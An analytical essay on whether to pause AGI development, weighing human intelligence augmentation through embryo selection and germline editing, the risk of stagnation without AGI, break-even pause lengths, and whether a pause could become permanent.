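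One method is already on sale. Parents who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) can have a company read the DNA of each embryo, add up the effects of many genetic variants into a score, and pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. The expected gain depends on how much the embryos of one couple differ and how well the score predicts differences within a family, as *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains. Relative to the average embryo, it is

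gain in IQ points = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves it because embryos from the same parents have only about half the genetic variance of unrelated people. i(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for ten embryos. If the score predicts 10% of the variation, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos should add about 5 IQ points.

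A better figure for R² comes from Nucleus Genomics, which sells this service. In September 2026 it published a model that explains about 19% of the variation within families, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. With ten embryos, the formula then gives a gain of 7.1 points, and the company's own estimate is 7.2. Nucleus also quotes a difference of 14.3 points, but that compares the highest-scoring embryo with the lowest, which parents would not otherwise choose deliberately. Gwern's *Embryo selection* put the gain at about 3 points with the best score available in 2016, and calculated a ceiling of about 9 for scores of this type. The last column below uses the R² of 33% used to calculate that ceiling.

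| Embryos to choose from | R² = 10% | R² = 19% | R² = 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 7 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 8 points | 12 points | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 11 points | 15 points | 20 points |

Each extra embryo adds less to the expected gain than the one before. With a genetic score that predicts 19% of the variation in IQ, a couple would need more embryos than there are atoms in the observable universe to gain 105 points from one round of selection. Very bright parents would start closer to the target, but even if their embryos averaged 145, that average would still be 60 points short.

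The 7 points are a projection. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry and has not followed any children whose parents used it. Testing on siblings is the right method because, as Alexander explains in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, some early scores picked up genes that were merely common in prosperous families, which do not help a couple choose between their embryos. In September an American advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ, and recommended that it change or drop some of its claims. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine holds that clinics should not yet offer this kind of screening.

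### Editing genes and connecting brains

Benson-Tilsen expects success from germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome scientists have chosen or altered. In one version, laboratory technicians would put cells through meiosis, the division that shuffles genes to make eggs and sperm, keep the best result, and repeat the process many times. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could raise a genetic score for IQ by ten standard deviations, for very roughly $100,000 per genome. He assumes the score predicts a little over a tenth of the variation in IQ, so about a third of the increase would show up in IQ itself, a gain of 50 points.

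By his own arithmetic, his favourite method would provide less than half the IQ gain he wants, and the rest would have to come from chance. If children averaged 50 points above normal and otherwise varied about as much as people do now, roughly one in ten thousand would reach an IQ of 205, so a million such births might produce a hundred of them. This estimate assumes that the effects of genetic variants would keep adding up as they do in ordinary people, even in combinations that no living person has.

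Nobody can yet carry out the procedure. The main obstacle is that the DNA in an egg or sperm carries chemical marks that control which genes are active, and scientists do not fully know how to give a laboratory-grown cell the marks a healthy embryo needs. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* reports that Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, another screening company, thinks making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away". In the meantime, he would prioritize growing eggs in the laboratory, because the small number of embryos in an IVF cycle limits how much selection can achieve.

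The companies that want to edit embryos are small and often fail. In October, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, that Bootstrap Bio had run out of money and Manhattan Genomics had broken up after its founders quarrelled. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough. A third company, Preventive, had raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who is therefore funding a small part of Yudkowsky's alternative to AGI as well as AGI itself. One of Manhattan's founders started Origin Genomics in March, and it is still trying to show that it can safely correct disease-causing genes, according to Stein (2026) in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. The developmental biologist Robin Lovell-Badge told the *Financial Times* that embryo editing might prove useful against disease,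 but that most of the start-ups lack scientific credibility and attempts to enhance intelligence are very dubious.

Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But getting the editing molecules into enough brain cells is hard, and they can damage DNA. Many of the relevant genes also have their effect before adulthood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

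Benson-Tilsen thinks an implant connecting a brain to a computer would do little for original thought, because nobody knows what the computer should compute. He sees more promise in connecting distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people. For a single brain, he guesses that a large effect would take more than a million connections. Present implants provide fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Yudkowsky's list of long shots in 2023 included scanning a brain and running it as software. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is the most dangerous method, because a half-finished emulation could turn out to be a major advance towards AGI.

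### Waiting for the children

Benson-Tilsen admits in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) that germline engineering is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. He does not expect adult methods to be much faster. Researchers can learn which genes matter from the billions of people already alive, but each new treatment for adults would need its own experiment lasting months or years, and probably many in a row.

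He replies that nobody should be confident AGI is so close. He thinks current systems get most of their skill by copying what people have already worked out, and have shown little ability to form good new concepts. That was easier to believe before AI began to settle famous open problems, whose solutions were not in anything people had written. His other reply does not depend on a forecast. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it does, and augmentation would make the world safe in 50 years, then speeding augmentation up to 40 years lowers the total risk by about 5 percentage points, the chance that AGI would have arrived in between. This is a good argument for funding a neglected field. But on the same assumption, AGI has an 87% chance of arriving before year 40, so augmentation would usually come too late without a halt.

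Yudkowsky and Soares write that augmentation cannot run alongside AI development, because even people much smarter than Einstein could not solve alignment under the time pressure of a race. They want a large number of such people to have years or decades to work. One estimate in the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong germline engineering technically possible in five or ten years. If the children then take twenty years to grow up and ten or twenty more to do the work, the halt in AI development has to last 35 to 50 years.

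Better chips and algorithms would make such a long halt very hard to maintain. Many people whom AGI could have saved might also die during it. If a safe AGI would prevent every death, as in the earlier comparison, a 40-year wait has to remove a 30% risk of extinction to save as many lives as it loses. That is within Alexander's range and far below Yudkowsky's estimate, so the plan makes much more sense for Yudkowsky than for somebody who accepts Alexander's lower figure of 20%.

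Genetic enhancement also poses an awkward political problem. Grace's best evidence that rival countries can hold back a tempting technology was that hardly any of them modify human genes, but Yudkowsky needs countries to drop that restraint while adopting a similar one for AI. Many countries prohibit editing embryos for reproduction, and in 2025 three gene and cell therapy organizations proposed a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Alexander himself has said that genetic enhancement would be easier to ban than AI.

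### What would they do with it?

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is entirely reasonable to worry that enhanced people might seize power. They expect the danger to be manageable if these people start out visibly altruistic, become smarter slowly and work in a well-designed institution. These conditions suit adult volunteers, but the method Benson-Tilsen thinks will work produces babies, who cannot consent or be chosen for visible altruism and may grow up with no interest in alignment. Benson-Tilsen also does not want a chosen team. He assumes everyone would have access to the technology, because restricting it would be unfair and probably impossible, and he hopes some of the children would happen to combine great intelligence with wisdom.

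Many smarter humans might go to work on AI. Benson-Tilsen, who supports augmentation, collected the arguments against it in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He does not believe all of them, but some give him pause. Greater intelligence most speeds up research that depends on hard new ideas, including the theoretical work that brings AGI closer in the long run. People can do this work on ordinary computers, so it is much harder to police than a huge data center. A few brilliant people would do less to speed up changes in law and public opinion, which depend on persuasion and patient legwork. They might also speed up alignment research less, because it offers fewer useful experiments and requires more humility about one's own ideas. These effects could be especially harmful during a halt that works by limiting computing power.

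Benson-Tilsen counters these arguments in *HIA and X-risk part 1* with a reversal test, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used to expose bias in favour of the status quo. Benson-Tilsen says that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and that the present level of intelligence is implausible as the exact optimum. Making people more intelligent would therefore probably reduce the risk.

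He acknowledges that this is not a proof. The test's first answer is doubtful for AGI, because a sufficiently less intelligent humanity could not build it. The test could then support lowering intelligence as easily as raising it. Benson-Tilsen also lists, among his own objections, a reason the present level might be special: laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change could weaken society's control over dangerous technology. The test works better for a gain of a few points, which institutions could absorb, than for the gain of 50 or 105 that the plan requires.

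Benson-Tilsen also expects smarter AI researchers to see the danger sooner and stop. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one reader replies that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are working to prevent an AI catastrophe. Ten years ago, the reason could have been that they had never heard of the problem. If intelligence has so little effect on whether people take the danger seriously, a generation of geniuses might be better at building AGI without being much more inclined to wait.

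## Would a world without AGI stagnate or decline?

People who oppose a halt often say that a world without AGI would stagnate. Alexander largely agrees, and expects worse. In his October 2023 Astral Codex Ten essay *Pause For Thought*, he estimated about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world, and a more than 50% chance that a world without AI would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a hundred years.

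He thought the most likely disaster was a plague made with synthetic biology. If people avoided that, he expected the world to become poorer and its institutions worse because of slower growth, more authoritarian and intolerant politics, mob rule, falling birth rates and genetic decline (the idea that people with genes for lower ability have more children). He spent little time worrying about these trends because he thought they would take a few generations to reach a crisis, and that technology would change everything first. A ban on AI would take away the technology he was counting on, and the only other one he knew of that was as powerful was genetic enhancement.

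Alexander still favored short pauses. He wrote that he did not have to support a faster race to AI just because 20% is smaller than 50%, because a short, well-designed pause could make AI much safer and add little to the risk of decline.

People often confuse this forecast with the claims that a pause would become permanent and that stopping AGI would also stop other technology. Any of the three could be true without the others. Growth might depend on AGI in the long run even if a pause lasted only two years, and a permanent ban on AGI might not harm medicine or energy.

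### Does growth depend on AGI?

Alexander supported his forecast with links to other essays. David Mathers, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Astral Codex Ten piece, objected that these essays did not support it. One was about research slowing down rather than a collapse. Another was about cost disease, the steady rise in the price of services such as teaching, but that rise has accompanied two centuries of growth. A second reader added that growth causes cost disease, because it appears when productivity rises faster in some industries than in others. Alexander also linked to one of his own essays on birth rates and genes, which, according to Mathers, argued that world population would still be growing slightly in 2100 and that genetic change would lower average IQ very little.

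Fertility figures have since become slightly worse. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations put world fertility at about 2.25 children per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990 and not far above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable. It expected the population to rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s, then fall to about 10.2 billion by 2100, still well above the current level. Some countries will shrink much sooner.

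The decline in research productivity is more worrying. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared American economic growth with the number of researchers and found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. The economy kept growing because the country kept adding researchers. If the trend continued, another century of steady growth would take about 200 times as many researchers, more than a world population that peaks at 10.3 billion could supply. Jones later modeled an economy in which ideas come from people and the population shrinks, and found that living standards level off.

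So the evidence supports slower growth much better than it supports decline. Venezuela's economy collapsed mainly because of how the country was governed, and a shortage of new ideas would not cause the same collapse everywhere else. Alexander's 50% therefore rests mostly on engineered plagues and bad politics. Nobody has a trend line to extrapolate for those, so the figure is a guess, like his 20%.

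AGI could supply the missing researchers, since copying a program is much faster than raising a scientist. But AI short of AGI can supply some of them too. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, grants that advanced AI would save lives. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) argues that developers could put their resources into specialized models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and that people have barely begun to use the general models they already have. In 2023, Alexander imagined a world that never got AI. A world that stopped advancing AI at the end of 2026 would still have systems that can settle famous open problems in mathematics, so a shortage of researchers should do it less harm.

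A world without AGI would be in no less danger from plagues, and existing models might help somebody make one. However, AGI would not obviously solve the other problems Alexander fears. Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, thought the greatest danger from AI was that it would concentrate power. A dictator has to keep human officials loyal, but AI could do their work without objecting. If Pope is right, AGI could bring about the authoritarian politics that Alexander hoped it would save people from.

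### Would other technology stop too?

A ban on AGI could hold back other technology. Believers in the single dial think a ban would make the public more hostile to technology in general, but as shown earlier, the history of nuclear power and housing in America gives little support to the strong version of that idea. A ban would affect computer chips more directly. Chip makers now pay for better factories largely by selling to AI companies, and if those sales fell, chips would improve more slowly for weather forecasters and drug designers as well.

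The size of this effect depends on what the ban covers. Grace's broad 2022 definition of slowing down AI included moving money and people from dangerous projects to other AI work, and halting a category of research until its safety was reasonably certain. The first kind of policy would leave plenty of room for narrow AI in medicine. It might even speed up narrow AI, because researchers who could no longer build ever larger general models would need other work. A total stop lasting decades would be much more damaging, since governments would eventually have to restrict ordinary computers.

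Under Yudkowsky's plan, smarter humans could also invent new medicines and machines, though only decades into a halt.

### How much would a pause have to achieve?

Alexander's two numbers are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose that AGI has a 20% chance of causing disaster if companies build it now, and that a safe AGI would end all the other dangers. Suppose also that decline is as bad as extinction, and that the danger of going without AGI is the same every year. A 50% chance over a century then works out at about 0.7% a year. To break even, a pause of *T* years must reduce the risk from AI to

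*r* = 1 − 0.8 × 2^(*T*/100)

Here 0.8 is the chance of a good outcome without a pause. The power of 2 grows with the length of the pause, because the AI built afterward must be safer to make up for the risk people ran during the pause.

But Alexander expects decline to come late, so the early years of a pause would carry less risk. In the last column below, the total danger over the century is still 50%, but it starts at zero and grows in proportion to the time passed.

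| Length of pause | AI risk must fall from 20% to (same danger every year) | AI risk must fall from 20% to (growing danger) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 19% | just under 20% |
| 10 years | 14% | 19% |
| 30 years | 1.5% | 15% |
| 40 years | impossible | 11% |

A two-year pause would be worthwhile even if it made AGI only slightly safer. If the danger of waiting is the same every year, a thirty-year pause would have to make AGI almost perfectly safe, and after about 32 years even perfect safety would not make up for the wait. If the danger grows over time, that limit is about 57 years. On Alexander's assumptions, the truth is probably somewhere between the two columns, because somebody could release an engineered plague long before birth rates or bad institutions caused a crisis.

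Counting decline as being as bad as extinction makes long pauses look worse. Yudkowsky and Soares made their exception for AGI because extinction leaves nobody to recover, whereas people in a poor, badly governed world could still recover. Alexander did not say how much of his 50% was extinction and how much was decline. If half of it were extinction and we ignored decline, a 30-year pause would only have to reduce the AI risk to about 13%, even if the danger stayed the same every year.

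In *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, the best time to end a pause and deploy AGI is when the risk from it has fallen to a certain level. In the essay's example, the risk from AGI falls by a tenth each year and the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, so waiting is worthwhile until the AGI risk is down to about 1%. Waiting is riskier at Alexander's 0.7% a year, so he should end the pause at about 6.5%. Starting from a 20% risk, that would take 11 years and raise the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 87%.

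The essay adds that most people care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and that since they will die of something else before long, they should accept a larger risk from AGI than is best for the species. Grace noticed the same temptation in 2022. A delay hardly matters to people born later, but people alive now could die just before a utopia.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares fairly complain that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the dying whether they want their families to risk a rogue superintelligence for a possible cure. They instead recommend brain preservation for the sick and dying. They think it offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence and endangers nobody else. But nobody has ever revived a preserved brain. The method can work only if later generations keep the brains safe and become much better at medicine,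 and in the world Alexander fears they would do neither.

All of this assumes that a pause makes AI safer. Alexander wrote in 2023 that a lot depended on whether alignment researchers needed better models to experiment on. The few he had asked told him they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4. Researchers now have far more capable models to study, so a lack of good enough models is a weaker objection to pausing than it was then. Yudkowsky would reject the assumption that risk falls by a tenth a year, since he expects today's researchers to make very little progress however long they have.

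### Has Alexander changed his mind?

In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander still puts a mutual pause first, much as he did in 2023. He was then willing to consider a strong pause if many countries joined and a weaker one if they did not. The possible length of such a pause has since changed. Mowshowitz describes Alexander's Plan A as a combination of several global pause plans from the scenarios in *AI 2040*. Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander and others, favors an international deal of this kind. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", much longer than America's lead over China.

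A ten-year pause would be easy to justify on Alexander's 2023 numbers, but a 30-year pause would be hard to justify unless the decline came as late as he expected. His published estimates of the danger from AI go up to one in three, though, and a higher estimate makes long pauses easier to justify. If AGI built now had a one in three chance of causing disaster, a 30-year pause would have to lower that risk to about 18% to be worthwhile, even if the danger of going without AI were the same every year. It is unclear whether he still puts that danger at 50%, and the AI models that already exist are a reason to lower that estimate.

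He also doubted in 2023 that any pause could last much longer than that. An online calculator that predicted when AI would transform the world gave 2040, and he could not push the date beyond 2070 even when he changed the settings to severely limit everyone's computing power. This partly reassured him.

### Would a pause ever end?

Grace thinks people worry far too much about a pause that never ends. In her list of disagreements from November 2026, she compares those who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. If AGI is as wonderful as its supporters believe, she writes, people are unlikely to forget about it, and forever is a long time. She suspects that those who fear a permanent pause trust themselves to make good choices but not the people who come after them. She admits that the opposing view seems so odd to her that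 she may be missing something.

She may be, because people can remember that a thing is good and still fail to allow it. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made this argument in *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause* (2023). As Astral Codex Ten summarizes it, supposedly temporary bans on testing nuclear weapons above ground and on some kinds of genetic engineering became permanent, and regulators stopped the construction of nuclear plants for decades without formally banning it. Barnett thought an indefinite pause on AI would either collapse, after which AI would leap forward on chips that had kept improving, or require ever harsher pressure on countries that refused to join, and probably a global police state. He was much less sure that a brief pause would do harm, and he was willing to consider licensing AI developers instead.

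Alexander thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship, since global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or obey them. But he could imagine a permanent pause without a dictatorship. California has come close to banning new houses, he wrote, and a hundred years ago people would have said that only an extremely competent police state could do that. Barnett replied that when the Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926, critics feared roughly what happened. He also thought housing was a poor comparison, because a ban on AI cannot have exceptions. A ban in the United States would achieve little if somebody could train the same model in Switzerland.

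Alexander answered that governments can effectively ban things without really trying, just by making them annoying to do. Reasoning from the details, he did not believe this could stop AI for decades, but such things had surprised him so often that he thought it might. He thought rules might slow down chips and algorithms so much that civilization lost the ability to invent anything before AI became cheap enough to build despite them. He considered this more likely than a global police state.

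Grace's comparison does not address this part of the fear. Somebody who puts out a fire can still light a stove later to warm up, but Alexander worries about a society that can no longer light one. Barnett has the stronger argument about housing, however. San Francisco can refuse to build for fifty years while Texas builds, but a pause on AI fails as soon as one capable country leaves it, so it is harder to start and to keep forever than a zoning law. David Manheim, who wanted strict rules on dangerous AI, left the debate mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He still did not believe that countries would keep a policy indefinitely once everyone agreed it had no purpose.

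Some supporters of a pause would accept a permanent one. Holly Elmore, who organizes protests against AI companies, told Alexander that campaigners mostly want a long pause, during which either alignment succeeds or people at least stay alive. She asked him to consider that alignment might never succeed. In her view, a permanent pause would then be an unfortunate result of how hard alignment is, not a mistake by regulators.

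In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, published on 30 November, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) makes a newer argument for permanence, based on investment. Wolajacy argues that AI progress is driven only by Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing power, and by growing investment, which depends on momentum, the cost of debt and the mood of the markets. Progress no longer looks exponential, wolajacy says, once the yearly growth in companies' spending is taken into account. A pause would break the momentum, and frightened investors would be slow to return, so the result would probably be an AI winter, a long period in which funding and interest dry up and only Moore's law is left. Reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, wolajacy writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and considers never building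 superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

Some history supports this. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972 because governments stopped paying for it, even though everyone knows it is possible. If the AI industry dismissed its researchers and cancelled its data centers, it might take a long time to rebuild. But AI companies would still have products to sell during a pause, whereas the Moon landings never earned money. Investors also came back after both earlier AI winters, one in the 1970s and another that began in the late 1980s.

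Moore's law alone would eventually end the winter. If the price of computing power halves every two years, it falls a hundredfold in about 13 years, and many others can then afford a training run that only the richest companies can afford today. Chips may improve more slowly, particularly if AI companies stop buying them. A pause could still last much longer than its organizers planned, but it would become permanent only if civilization declined in the meantime.

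Yudkowsky could agree that never building superintelligence would be a great loss, since he wants smarter humans to build a safe one eventually. He differs from wolajacy on how dangerous AGI would be now and how likely a pause is to become permanent. Suppose a pause would cut the AI risk from 20% to 10%, and a permanent pause is as bad as extinction. The pause is then worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11%. The limit is 25% on Alexander's less gloomy view that a world without AI has an even chance of getting through the century. For somebody who thinks that AGI built now has a 95% chance of killing everyone, that a pause would reduce this to 50%, and that a permanent pause is as bad as extinction, the limit is 90%.

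Grace's claim that overregulation does almost no harm by comparison is therefore sound at Yudkowsky's odds. At Alexander's odds, a one in ten chance of never restarting would cancel about 40% of the pause's benefit even on the less gloomy view, so he has good reason to care how a pause would end.
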